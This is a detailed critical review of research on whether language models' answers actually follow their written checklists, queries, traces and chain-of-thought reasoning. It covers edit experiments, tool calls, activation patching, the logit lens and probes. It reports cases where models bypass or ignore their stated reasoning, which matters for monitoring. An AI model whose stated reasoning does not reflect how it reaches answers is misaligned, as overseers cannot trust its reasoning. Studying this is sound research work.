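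The AVeriTeC results are also inconsistent. The paper gives two sets of strong faithfulness rates for the eight smallest models under the standard instructions, averaging 0.48 in the main results and 0.27 in the experiment on stronger prompts. Falcon-3 3B has a rate of 0.75 in one and 0.36 in the other. AVeriTeC has only 178 claims, so a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, compared with about 3 on RiceChem, but that is far too small to explain the difference. The two sets of RiceChem numbers agree almost perfectly, so something about the AVeriTeC set-up must have changed. The lower numbers probably date from the first version of the study.

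### Different models receive different edits

A model gets a correction edit when its structure is wrong and a counterfactual edit when the structure is right, so a strong model will get mostly counterfactual edits and a weak one mostly corrections. Qwen-3 235B predicted 71% of the CRUXEval outputs correctly and Llama-3.2 3B only 20%, so their post-edit rates on that benchmark are probably based on rather different mixes of edits. This matters because Somov and colleagues find that models respond differently to the two kinds of edit.

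Corrections also don't always require a new answer. Suppose a model wrongly marks one checklist item True and another False. The corrected checklist has the same number of Trues, so a model that gave the right count the first time can repeat its answer and pass. The same can happen when a faulty query returned the right result by luck. Including such cases in the sample makes models look more responsive than they are.

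The protocol also lacks a control for the effect of making any edit at all. Pan and Pan include a placebo, an edit that keeps the meaning of the task the same and so shouldn't affect the answer. A similar control for a checklist could change one True to False and one False to True, which keeps the count the same. If grades still changed, the model would be responding to something other than the count.

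Somov and colleagues use deterministic decoding, in which the model always outputs the most probable continuation. This makes the results repeatable but hides partial effects. An edit might raise the probability of a grade of 6 from 5% to 45% while 7 remains the most probable grade, so the edit would appear to have no effect. The experiment also covers only the first half of the full test from the previous section, because the researchers change the structure but never the input.

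### Newer models

All twelve are open models from 2024 and 2025. Somov and colleagues explain that they need full control over the text in the model's reply, which most closed models don't allow. They also switched off the Qwen-3 models' built-in reasoning mode to keep the comparison fair. Leading models in late 2026 are much more capable and typically reason at length before filling in any form, so the percentages may not carry over to them.

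Pan and Pan's experiment is the closest test on newer models. They generated arithmetic problems in which each step uses the results of earlier steps. They gave a model the original problem and, separately, a version in which they overrode one intermediate value. A program computed the exact answer to the edited version, and a response counted as compliant only if it matched that answer.

| Model | Problems | Original answered correctly | Edited answered correctly |
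| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 79% | 44% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 200 | 67% | 56% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1,000 | 52% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 300 | 48% | 53% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 20 | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 17 | 100% | 53% |

This test does not replicate Somov and colleagues, because the edit is part of the task rather than a change to something the model has written. The model therefore has no earlier answer to stay consistent with, and its input doesn't conflict with its own checklist. That should make compliance easier, yet the rates are between 44% and 60%. The most interesting results are from Qwen3.8-Max and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, which solved every original problem but missed at least 40% of the edited ones. However, these results cover only 37 problems across the two models, and Gemini's count includes only valid responses.

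## Whether models ignore the structure or miscalculate from it

Suppose the teacher's rubric now has eight items. The model marks five of them True and gives the student a 5. The teacher then changes two of the False marks to True, so the rule gives 7, but the model writes 5 again.

The model may have ignored the edited checklist and graded directly from the student's answer, which reads like a 5. Or it may have worked through the edited checklist but miscalculated, losing its place in a run of Trues and arriving at 5 by accident.

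The edit experiments in the previous section don't distinguish between a model that ignores the structure and one that miscalculates from it, but the two failures need different remedies. A calculator, for example, would help only if the model was trying to count and miscounted. A single case, such as Qwen-3 8B writing 6 under a checklist with four Trues, rarely shows which failure occurred.

### Giving the calculation to a program

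Somov and colleagues tried to remove miscalculation by having code apply the decision rule. The experiment went as follows:

1. The model fills in the structure as before, with the input in view.
2. Instead of an answer, it writes a tool call, a line of text that tells other software to run a program. On RiceChem, the chemistry grading task, it copies its marks into a list such as `[True, False, True]` and passes the list to a program named `calculate_score`. The instructions forbid it to compute the grade itself.
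3. The program applies the rule, and its result counts as the model's answer.
4. The researchers edit the structure as before and place it in the model's reply, followed by "Final tool call:". The model writes a new call, and the program runs again.

On AVeriTeC, the fact-checking task, the model also passes a list of marks. On TabFact, it passes its table query word for word, and on CRUXEval, it passes the whole execution trace.

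The rates change accordingly. Let $\text{arg}_i$ be what the model passes to the program in case i before the edit, $\text{arg}_i^*$ what it passes afterwards, and exec the program's result. With $m_i^*$ for the edited structure, the new rates are

$$F_{ID}^{tool} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[C(\hat{m}_i) = \text{exec}(\text{arg}_i)\right]$$

$$F_{Strong}^{tool} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[C(\hat{m}_i) = \text{exec}(\text{arg}_i) \text{ and } C(m_i^*) = \text{exec}(\text{arg}_i^*)\right]$$

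and the gap is again the difference between them. Somov and colleagues treat this as a check that the model copied the structure correctly. It is slightly more lenient than that, because it compares results. A list with the right number of Trues in the wrong places would pass.

With the tool, the gaps mostly vanished, and the remaining gap was below 0.03 in most combinations of model and benchmark. On AVeriTeC it was at most 0.03 for every model, and on RiceChem it fell to 0.02 or less for the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On CRUXEval, the Qwen models had some of the largest gaps without the tool and the largest reductions with it.

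Two small models did not recover on RiceChem when given the tool. Gemma-2 2B's gap fell only from 0.36 to 0.26, and Falcon-3 3B's stayed at 0.18. Somov and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to write a correct tool call. They also report that the smallest Llama model failed outright on CRUXEval.

The improvement on AVeriTeC is smaller than reported. Somov and colleagues give the gaps without the tool as 0.63 for Qwen-3 8B and 0.62 for Qwen-3 1.7B, but the rates in the previous section's table produce gaps of 0.41 and 0.17. The larger numbers nearly match those in the study's first version, so the comparison is probably between new tool results and old baselines. The tool still narrows the gap, since 0.03 with the tool is well below 0.17 without it.

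### Two explanations that don't fit together

Somov and colleagues conclude that the gap is "largely computational", meaning that models fail mostly because they have trouble carrying out the rule. But they explain the results on individual benchmarks quite differently. On CRUXEval, they say capable models bypassed the trace and worked out the answer from the program. On AVeriTeC, they say models seem reluctant to revise a verdict once they have selected it. (The edited run no longer contains the earlier verdict, so a model can repeat it only by deriving it from the evidence again, which is the direct path.) They finally conclude that structures work as contextual signals and not as reliable bottlenecks.

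If the gap were nearly all miscalculation, that final conclusion would be wrong. The models' answers would depend on the structure, but the models would make mistakes when calculating from it.

The tool experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Suppose the imaginary common-cause grader from the first section, whose checklist has no effect on its grade, never makes a counting mistake. Without the tool, it ignores every edit to the checklist. With the tool, it only has to copy the edited checklist into a list, as instructed, and the program counts the Trues, so the grade follows every edit. Its gap falls to zero even though counting mistakes didn't cause it.

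The tool takes over the arithmetic and also blocks the direct path, because the student's answer can now affect the grade only by causing copying errors. Copying a list from a few lines above is also much easier than deciding on a grade with the student's answer in view. The gap should therefore shrink under either explanation. The same applies to CRUXEval, where Somov and colleagues take the recovery as confirmation that the failure was "active bypass rather than computational inability".

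On AVeriTeC, a third possibility is that the model didn't know the rule for combining Trues and Falses, since the instructions don't state one. The program receives only a list of these values, so it must contain a fixed rule, and the model no longer has to guess it. Some of the improvement could come from this alone.

The gaps that remain when the model uses the tool are more informative, because faulty arithmetic can't cause them. When Gemma-2 2B passes the wrong list to the tool after an edit, it may be miscopying the list or regrading the student's answer as it writes. Regrading would tend to change the edited item back to its old value, whereas miscopying would put errors anywhere in the list. Somov and colleagues report neither pattern.

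### How much miscounting could explain

Suppose a grader depends entirely on its checklist but miscounts with probability e, independently each time. Its self-consistency rate is 1 − e and its strong faithfulness rate is (1 − e)², so its gap is

$$(1-e) - (1-e)^2 = e(1-e).$$

A grader that miscounts 30% of the time would have a gap of 0.21 even if it never ignored an edit. If we estimate the miscount rate, e, from each model's self-consistency rate on RiceChem, this formula predicts an average gap of 0.19, and the actual average is 0.18. Real miscounts probably recur on the same awkward checklists, which would make the predicted gap smaller, but miscounting could still produce much of the gap that Somov and colleagues found on RiceChem.

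The gap is therefore a poor guide to which failure occurred, and comparing the match rates before and after the edit works better. An edited checklist is about as easy to count as the model's own, so if a model only miscounts, its answers should match the checklist about equally often before and after the edit, whereas if it ignores edits, they should match less often afterwards. The table gives the self-consistency rate (before) and the post-edit rate (after) for six of the twelve models.

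| Model | RiceChem, before | RiceChem, after | CRUXEval, before | CRUXEval, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Falcon-3 7B | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.16 |

On RiceChem, the four largest models here match the edited checklist about as often as their own, or slightly more often, so "largely computational" is a reasonable description of their failures. It doesn't fit Qwen-3 4B, which matched its own checklist 92% of the time but the edited one only 74%.

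The comparison is imperfect because most RiceChem edits are corrections, so a model that ignored the corrected checklist and graded the student directly would sometimes still give the right grade. But Llama-3.1 70B gave the right grade in only 29% of ordinary runs, so direct grading can't account for its post-edit rate of 77%.

On CRUXEval, Qwen-3 235B went from 74% to 16%. It correctly predicted 71% of program outputs when it had to write the whole trace itself. Finishing the calculation from a trace that is complete up to the last line should be easier, so inability is very unlikely to explain the drop. The model probably bypassed the trace here, and these rates support that reading much better than the tool result does.

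### Testing the rule without the input

Giving the model the edited checklist and the rule, without the question or the student's answer, would separate the two failures. If the model counts correctly, and goes wrong only when the student's answer is put back, it can carry out the rule and something in the input is interfering. If it still goes wrong, the problem is the counting. Recording which wrong grades the model gives would also help, since a model that ignores edits should repeat its old grade, while miscounts should scatter around the grade the edited checklist implies.

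Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, ran a control of this kind on a different task. They studied systems that choose an agent's next action from a list of options. Most of these systems do so without writing any text. They generated 1,200 situations, each with a log of past events and a numbered list of four rules. The system must apply the first rule whose condition holds, or take a default action if none does. The log establishes eight true-or-false facts. The rules depend on four of them, and the other four are distractors that each suggest a plausible action the rules don't call for.

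The systems chose an action from the log alone, from the facts alone, and from the log with some of the facts listed alongside it. The results for three of them were:

| System | Facts alone | Log alone | Log and relevant facts | Log and distractor facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JEV | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.974 | 0.751 |
| OpenAI Decisions | 1.000 | 0.792 | 0.964 | 0.757 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.994 | 0.797 | 0.967 | 0.705 |

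These systems apply the rules almost perfectly when given only the facts, and they answer separate questions about each fact almost perfectly from the log. When they have to do both at once, they choose the wrong action a fifth of the time. Researchers who looked only at the log-alone results might have concluded that the rules were too hard for the systems.

The list of relevant facts corresponds roughly to a filled-in checklist, and the log corresponds to the input. Accuracy was only about three points lower with both than with the facts alone. But Li and colleagues never edited the facts to contradict the log. A system that used both sources would lose little accuracy as long as they agreed, so the small drop doesn't show which source it would follow if an edit made them disagree.

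Clef-27B made mistakes even when it was given only the facts. Its own answers about the facts were entirely correct in 1,197 of the 1,200 situations, but when Li and colleagues gave it those answers together with the log, it chose correctly only 74.7% of the time. It often acted on a distractor.

SimpleJev-27B seems more like a system that ignores its structure. It made no errors when given only the facts, but when given the log and its own answers about the facts, it scored only 82.7%, or about 208 errors. Those answers contained 148 wrong values, so even if each one caused an error, about 60 errors would remain. In those cases the system had the right facts and could apply the rules to them, but still chose the wrong action.

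GPT-6.1, a reasoning model and the strongest system in the study, scored 1.000 from the facts alone and 0.928 from the log. It mainly had difficulty working out the facts from the log, rather than using them, since it got at least one relevant fact wrong in 60 of its 86 errors on the log.

### Evidence for each failure elsewhere

Models often make errors when carrying out a rule they know. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) reports that models understand formal rules but struggle to simulate them step by step, often losing track of the current state. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for a checklist because it comes from another language model's ratings of the failed attempts.

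In a cleaner set-up from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), the model receives a dictionary of values and, at each turn, the names of the entries to look up and add to a running sum. The prompt contains both the plan and the knowledge, and nothing else in it suggests a total, so a wrong sum points to an error in looking up or adding.

There is also evidence that models disregard a result when almost no calculation is left. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) tested Gemma2 27B on a game in which each of several buttons pays out at an unknown average rate. The model had to compute a score for every button, combining its past payouts with a bonus for having been tried rarely, and then press the button with the highest score. It identified the right button in 87% of its written calculations. When it did, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best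 of the buttons it had already tried. A model that can compute the scores should be able to pick the highest one. Gemma2 is an old model, though, and current models may act on their calculations much more often.

*PaperGuide* (2026) repeated the test with three options and the smaller Qwen 2.5-7B. When this model's reasoning was correct, its choice matched the reasoning 41.6% of the time, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. But its reasoning was correct in only 13.7% of steps, well below guessing, so the 41.6% figure comes from a small and unusual set of cases.

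The most direct comparison with the tool experiment is *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a study of maths models that write code, see its result, and then continue reasoning to their own answer. In one example, the code correctly returned 17, but the model reasoned its way to 18 and gave that as its answer. Xu and colleagues found that models overriding a correct result in this way accounted for at least 15% of errors for every model and dataset they analysed. This cannot happen in Somov and colleagues' design, because the program's result is automatically the answer. If their models had been free to write the grade after seeing the program's count, the gap might not have closed as fully.

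### What the tool costs

Accuracy, the share of answers that are actually correct, did not improve with the tool. These are the averages over the twelve models:

| Benchmark | Model answers | Program answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RiceChem | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| AVeriTeC | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| TabFact | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| CRUXEval | 0.40 | 0.30 |

On TabFact, models seem to have reached some correct answers through the direct path despite bad queries. Without the tool, they were right 49% of the time but agreed with their own query only 29% of the time. So in at least 20% of cases, a model answered correctly although its query implied a different answer or didn't run. With the tool, a bad query can't lead to a correct answer, and accuracy fell by 21 points, almost the same amount.

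Broken queries probably account for much of this. With the tool, Falcon-3 3B was right 7% of the time and Gemma-2 2B 6%, even though there were only two possible answers. If most of their queries produced no usable result, their self-consistency rates with the tool must also be very low, and so must their gaps. Somov and colleagues report only the gaps for the tool condition, so readers can't tell how many of the near-zero gaps on TabFact reflect successful copying.

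The tool call itself can also lower accuracy. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, tested this on grade-school maths problems with distracting text added. They compared ordinary reasoning, the tool-call format without any tools, a dummy tool that returned nothing useful, and a working calculator. Going from the format alone to the dummy tool lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 54 percentage points, and the working calculator restored only 21. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell by 38 points and recovered by 28. On questions that mainly required looking things up, the losses were much smaller for the larger models.

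Those models made repeated calls while reasoning, whereas Somov and colleagues ask for a single call at the end, so the damage in their experiment may be smaller. Adding a dummy tool to their experiment would still be useful. The model would copy the edited checklist into a call, get nothing back, and have to write the grade itself. If the gap still closed, the second copy of the checklist would have been enough to close it without the program's arithmetic.

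## How an answer can bypass the structure

When Qwen-3 235B failed to follow an altered execution trace on CRUXEval, it had probably worked out the output from the program, which was still in its context.

A language model may form something like an overall judgement of a student's answer before it writes anything. Each token passes through a stack of processing stages, called layers, which turn it into long lists of numbers called activations. Attention lets later tokens draw on the activations of earlier ones, so by the time the model has read the whole answer, its activations may already contain that judgement. If the model uses the judgement to produce both the checklist and the grade, the judgement is their common cause, as in the common-cause graph.

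A model can also bypass the checklist at the last moment. It may fill in the items without forming an overall judgement, then grade directly from the student's answer when it reaches "Grade:". Editing the checklist doesn't change the grade whether the model judges the answer early or late, but only an early judgement would be detectable in the activations before the checklist is complete.

A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of calculation it can chain together without writing anything down. It may be able to handle a short program or a simple claim within that limit, but not a long calculation. If this account is right, answers should bypass the structured steps most often on tasks that the model can solve without them.

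### Changing the instruction and the reasoning separately

Bao and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and other models of its time, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, but the contrast between tasks is unusually clear. They gave GPT-3.5 long additions, multiplications and grade-school maths word problems from GSM8K, then changed either the reasoning or the instruction while keeping the other the same. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

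| What the model had in front of it | Addition | GSM8K | Multiplication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Its own reasoning | 78.2 | 74.2 | 45.4 |
| Correct reasoning | 76.8 | 100.0 | 63.8 |
| Its own reasoning with random numbers | 76.4 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Its own reasoning, reworded instruction | 53.2 | 74.2 | 48.8 |
| Its own reasoning, hint at a wrong answer | 22.8 | 74.6 | 41.2 |

On addition problems, the reasoning hardly affected GPT-3.5's answers. The model did about as well with random numbers in its reasoning as with a perfect worked solution, and even with the perfect solution it got almost a quarter of the sums wrong. A hint at a wrong answer lowered its accuracy by 55 points, although the reasoning stayed the same. The pattern reversed on GSM8K, where random numbers lowered accuracy by 72 points and the hint didn't lower it at all.

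The hint shows that something outside the reasoning can change the answer, but a model that copies a number from the user isn't solving the problem directly. The random numbers are better evidence of direct calculation. If a model gets 76% of long additions right after the numbers in its reasoning have been replaced with random ones, it must be calculating the sums from the question. Bao and colleagues report similar evidence from unedited runs, in which more than 60% of GPT-3.5's incorrect reasoning in addition led to a correct answer.

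The model may have reasoned from the steps less than the GSM8K scores suggest. Worked solutions to these problems normally end with the final result, so a model that copied the last number and ignored the earlier steps would score about 100% with the correct solution and about 0% with random numbers.

### Reasoning models

In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) extended the method to reasoning models, which produce a long stretch of thinking before a shorter solution and an answer. They put random content into the thinking or the solution, or hinted at a wrong answer in the instruction. The table compares GPT-4, which has no separate thinking stage, with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Each pair of numbers gives the percentage of correct answers, first with the model's own solution and then with random content in it.

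| Task | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | 99.8 → 99.4 | 99.6 → 27.8 |
| Multiplication | 81.6 → 4.0 | 99.0 → 65.2 |
| ProofWriter (logic) | 70.8 → 62.6 | 89.3 → 79.3 |
| FOLIO (logic) | 68.6 → 63.7 | 79.9 → 63.7 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 68.8 → 68.3 | 80.7 → 74.0 |

GPT-4's results fit the prediction well. It could evidently add nine-digit numbers without the written steps, but it couldn't multiply three-digit ones. On GSM8K, its score fell only from 94.6% to 93.2%, whereas the weaker GPT-3.5 had lost nearly all of its accuracy.

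DeepSeek-R1 does not fit the prediction. Addition should be no harder for it than for GPT-4, and its thinking, which the researchers left intact in this test, presumably contained the right sum. Yet random content in the short solution lowered its accuracy to 28%, so a model that can solve a task unaided may still base its answer on the written solution.

Fu and colleagues sorted each combination of model and task by causal graph. The reasoning models followed a chain in 63% of cases and the others in 30%. The second group includes models as old as Llama 2, so a fairer comparison is between three 32-billion-parameter models from the same family, each tested on six tasks. QwQ-32B, trained mainly by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, followed a chain on five tasks. A model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's output and one with ordinary instruction training each did so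 on three. Fu and colleagues conclude that this kind of reinforcement learning strengthens the link between reasoning and answer, while imitation doesn't. A difference of two tasks out of six is weak evidence for that, though they also report that the link grew stronger during such training.

"Chain" here means only that random content in the reasoning lowered accuracy by a statistically significant amount and that the hint didn't. On MATH500, a set of harder maths problems, DeepSeek-R1 counts as a chain even though it still got 86% right with random content in its solution, compared with 96% without. Fu and colleagues never changed the question, so the model could have got those correct answers from the question or from its thinking.

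The accuracy figures are more useful than the categories, which are not very stable. Four older models appear in both papers with the same six tasks, and 7 of the 24 combinations of model and task changed category from one paper to the other. GPT-4 on GSM8K was classified as a chain in 2024, but in 2025 it was classified as a case where neither the reasoning nor the instruction mattered. The later paper uses only harmful changes and treats any gain in accuracy as zero, which may explain some of the differences.

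### Accuracy without a structure

Asking for the answer alone is a simpler way to find out whether a model has a direct path to it. Somov and colleagues ran this test on three of their four benchmarks with every model except Qwen-3 235B. Their published averages with a structure include that model, so the last column shows averages recalculated for the eleven models tested both ways.

| Benchmark | Without a structure | With a structure, 12 models | With a structure, same 11 models |
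| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AVeriTeC | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| RiceChem | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| TabFact | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.47 |

Models seem most likely to bypass the checklist on AVeriTeC, because they get 82% of the verdicts right from the claim and the evidence alone. Somov and colleagues take this as a sign that models can infer the verdict directly. Among self-consistent cases, failures after an edit are also more common on AVeriTeC than on RiceChem or TabFact.

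A model that can answer directly may still use a checklist when it has one. If the models had bypassed the checklist, their accuracy should have stayed near 0.82. It fell by about 21 points, so the checklist, or the request to fill it in, must have affected many outputs. Some models may have followed the checklist to a wrong verdict, since the instructions don't explain how to combine the items, and some may have written verdicts that the scoring program couldn't read. Only Llama-3.1 8B had the same accuracy with and without the checklist, 0.72.

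On RiceChem the two scores are equal and low. Somov and colleagues attribute this to the need to add up rubric items, which is hard to do by overall impression. But a model with low accuracy may still be bypassing the structure, since that only requires it to form its own grade and stick to it, even if the grade is wrong.

The TabFact comparison is hard to use. Without a query, Qwen-3 32B scored 0.28 and Qwen-3 1.7B scored 0.11 on questions with two possible answers, where guessing would score about 0.5. These low scores are almost certainly due to badly formatted answers rather than wrong judgements. Falcon-3 7B, by contrast, scored 0.86 without a query and 0.56 with one.

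### Larger models

If bypassing the structure depends on a model's ability, larger models should do it more on tasks where a direct solution is feasible. Results from the six Qwen-3 models seem to support this. The table gives the gap for each model and, in brackets, the share of self-consistent cases that failed after the edit.

| Size (billions of parameters) | CRUXEval accuracy | CRUXEval gap | RiceChem gap |
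| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.7 | 0.26 | 0.13 (50%) | 0.27 (61%) |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.32 (67%) | 0.24 (26%) |
| 8 | 0.46 | 0.25 (45%) | 0.11 (17%) |
| 14 | 0.51 | 0.32 (59%) | 0.15 (18%) |
| 32 | 0.55 | 0.42 (64%) | 0.10 (12%) |
| 235 | 0.71 | 0.58 (78%) | 0.13 (16%) |

From the smallest model to the largest, the gap more than quadruples on CRUXEval but halves on RiceChem. Somov and colleagues suggest that models that are better at coding can compute the output straight from the program, while models that are better at grading are better at counting the checklist items. The CRUXEval gap nearly disappears with a tool, which fits this explanation but would also fit others.

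CRUXEval shows a rise partly because the smallest model's low self-consistency rate limits how large its gap can be. The percentages in brackets correct for this and rise much less steeply, from 50% to 78%, with a dip at 8 billion parameters. The larger models probably also received more counterfactual edits.

The other families don't show the same trend. Among the Llama models, the failure rate on CRUXEval falls with size, from 39% at 3 billion parameters to 31% at 8 billion and 28% at 70 billion. Llama-3.1 70B predicts about as many outputs correctly as Qwen-3 8B or 14B, but it follows edited traces considerably more often than either. The way the Qwen models were trained may affect their failure rate as much as their ability does.

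### Answers that form before the steps are finished

An early judgement should leave traces in a model's activations, and several groups have looked for them in free-form reasoning. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven sets of reasoning problems. "Performative" reasoning is text that a model keeps writing after it has settled on an answer.

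Researchers in one study used the logit lens, which converts an intermediate layer's activations into probabilities for the next token, as if that layer were the last. At the end of each reasoning step, they checked whether the probability of the correct answer exceeded 0.3 and whether the text had already stated that answer. The two checks agreed on 61.9% of steps. Of the roughly 168,000 mismatches, 58% were what they call confabulated steps, where the probability barely moved while the model kept writing.

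These figures depend on some rough choices. On a true-or-false question, a model that can't distinguish the right answer from the wrong one would give each a probability of about 0.5 and so pass the threshold. The text check searches for the answer string anywhere in the reasoning so far, so a short string can match by coincidence. Li and colleagues report that varying the threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 made little difference. They also report that removing the answer's direction from the activations changed whether the final answer was correct in up to 55% of cases. The internal signal therefore affects the final answer in at least some models and tasks.

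They also tested whether the confabulated steps were needed. In 2,088 cases with no other type of mismatch, they cut the reasoning at a confabulated step and asked for the answer. Accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher than when they cut the same reasoning at a random step, and 2.8 points higher than when they cut it one or two steps away.

The larger number is less impressive than it looks because, when several steps qualified, the researchers cut at the one with the highest probability of the correct answer, while a random cut often falls before the model has got that far. In the same test, cutting at steps where the probability jumped suddenly gave an even larger advantage over a random cut, 16.1 points. Li and colleagues had expected those steps to be necessary, but they now think the jumps mark the point where the answer is complete.

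The average hides a difference between tasks. The table compares cuts at a confabulated step with cuts one or two steps away.

| Problems | Cases | Difference in accuracy (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ProsQA (planning) | 39 | +10.3 |
| Logical deduction | 400 | +8.0 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 325 | +7.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 400 | +4.5 |
| MATH-500 | 363 | −0.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 161 | −0.6 |
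| PrOntoQA (chains of logic) | 400 | −4.5 |

The effect vanishes on the two sets with the heaviest calculation, MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond. The negative result on PrOntoQA is not statistically significant, but a second test supports it. In that test, the researchers kept the reasoning complete and replaced one step with text of the same length from another problem. Across 1,733 cases, replacing a confabulated step lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. On PrOntoQA alone, the loss was 8.8 points. Replacing a random step lowered accuracy by only 2.1 points on average, so most single steps are dispensable, possibly because reasoning repeats itself. A model can depend heavily on its reasoning as a whole even if losing one redundant sentence doesn't lower its accuracy.

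### Where in the reasoning the influence lies

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured the influence of individual steps on a finer scale. They corrupted one step, cut everything after it, and recorded how far the correct answer's lead over its nearest rival shrank. They measured the lead in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, and scaled it so that different models are comparable:

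$$\text{NLDD} = \frac{\text{lead}_{\text{clean}} - \text{lead}_{\text{corrupt}}}{|\text{lead}_{\text{clean}}|} \times 100$$

If the lead falls from 4 to 1, the score is 75. A score near zero means the corruption made little or no difference to the lead, and a negative score means it increased the lead. The table gives the average score for three models and the step at which each model's score peaks, which Ye and colleagues call the reasoning horizon.

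| Model | GSM8K score | Peak (of 8 steps) | PrOntoQA score | Peak (of 16 steps) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 96.7 | 6 | 20.6 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 96.1 | 5 | 84.3 | 16 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 61.5 | 6 | −52.5 | 11 |

Ye and colleagues put the horizon at 70–85% of the way through the reasoning and say that later steps have little or even negative influence. The peaks in their table are more spread out, ranging from 63% to 100% of the way through when a third task with brackets is included. For two models on PrOntoQA, the peak is the last step, so there is no decay afterwards. A late peak is also poor evidence that the answer formed early, because if these models' answers had been fixed at the start, a mistake three-quarters of the way through should have had little effect.

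Ye and colleagues acknowledge another ambiguity in the design. Because they cut the reasoning after the corrupted step, a low score can mean either that the model ignores that step or that the earlier steps were already enough to reach the answer.

Gemma answered 99% of the PrOntoQA questions correctly, and corrupting its reasoning made it more confident in the right answer. Ye and colleagues conclude that Gemma had computed the answer in advance and that the reasoning only interfered. But the wording of the corruption may also explain the result. In their example, the corruption changes "Every wumpus is a zumpus" to "No wumpus is a zumpus", and the correct answer is False. The extra "No" shortly before the answer could push a model towards False even if the model hadn't bypassed its reasoning. Ye and colleagues don't report separate scores for questions with True and False answers, which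 would settle which explanation is right.

### Replacing the activations behind the reasoning

Editing the text always leaves open how the model reads it. *Bypassing the Rationale* therefore uses activation patching, which replaces a model's activations at chosen positions with those from another run. The researchers ran each question with and without reasoning text. At one layer at a time, they replaced the activations at the reasoning positions with those from the run without reasoning, and measured how much the log-probability of the reference answer dropped. They also patched the same number of random positions elsewhere as a control. Apart from safeguards against tiny values, the index is

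$$\text{CMI} = \frac{\max(0,\ D_{\text{reasoning}} - D_{\text{control}})}{D_{\text{reasoning}} + D_{\text{control}}},$$

where each D is a drop. An index of 1 means that only the reasoning positions matter, and 0 means that they matter no more than any others.

Most of the averages were close to zero. On 20 questions that require some general knowledge and a few steps of inference, Phi-4-mini-reasoning averaged 0.082, the much larger phi-4 averaged 0.0065, and Qwen3-4B averaged exactly zero. *Bypassing the Rationale* interprets near-zero averages as a possible sign of bypass and suggests that training for reasoning matters more than size.

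However, the paper gives another explanation for a low average. Attention may copy information from the reasoning to other positions in an early layer. Patching the reasoning positions in a later layer then has no effect, even though the answer depends on what they contained. Averaging over all layers therefore makes a model that uses its reasoning only in an early layer look as if it doesn't use it at all.

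The prompts are also very different from a model's own reasoning. For the general-knowledge questions, the "reasoning" consists of facts and sub-questions from the dataset. The paper reports "near-total bypass" for a set of ten questions about common misconceptions. But the "reasoning" for those questions is just the sentence "Let's think step by step", followed immediately by the answer, so there were no intermediate steps to bypass.

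The part of the study most relevant to the prediction uses 20 GSM8K problems and DialoGPT-large, an old chatbot model. The index ranged from 0 on five problems to 0.87 on another, and the paper reports higher values on problems that need more computation. But if difficulty is measured by how low a probability the model assigns to the correct answer without the reasoning, the correlation between difficulty and the index across the 20 problems is only about 0.13, and one of the hardest problems has an index of 0.

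### Easy and hard questions

The best evidence for the prediction comes from Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, who studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They compared exam questions that mostly test recall, from MMLU-Redux, with the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond. At many points in the reasoning, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

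- A probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations, predicted the answer.
- The researchers cut the reasoning off and had the model answer at once.
- A second language model read the reasoning so far and reported which answer, if any, it had reached.

On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, long before the second model could tell the answer from the text. On the science questions, all three began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues summarise this as the average difference between how fast the probe's accuracy changes and how fast the second model's does. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. The contrast was smaller for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227. Stopping the reasoning as soon as the probe was confident cut the text by up to 80% on the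 recall questions and 30% on the science questions, with similar accuracy.

Model size also had the expected effect. On the recall questions, the probe could read the full-sized DeepSeek-R1's answer almost immediately. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning.

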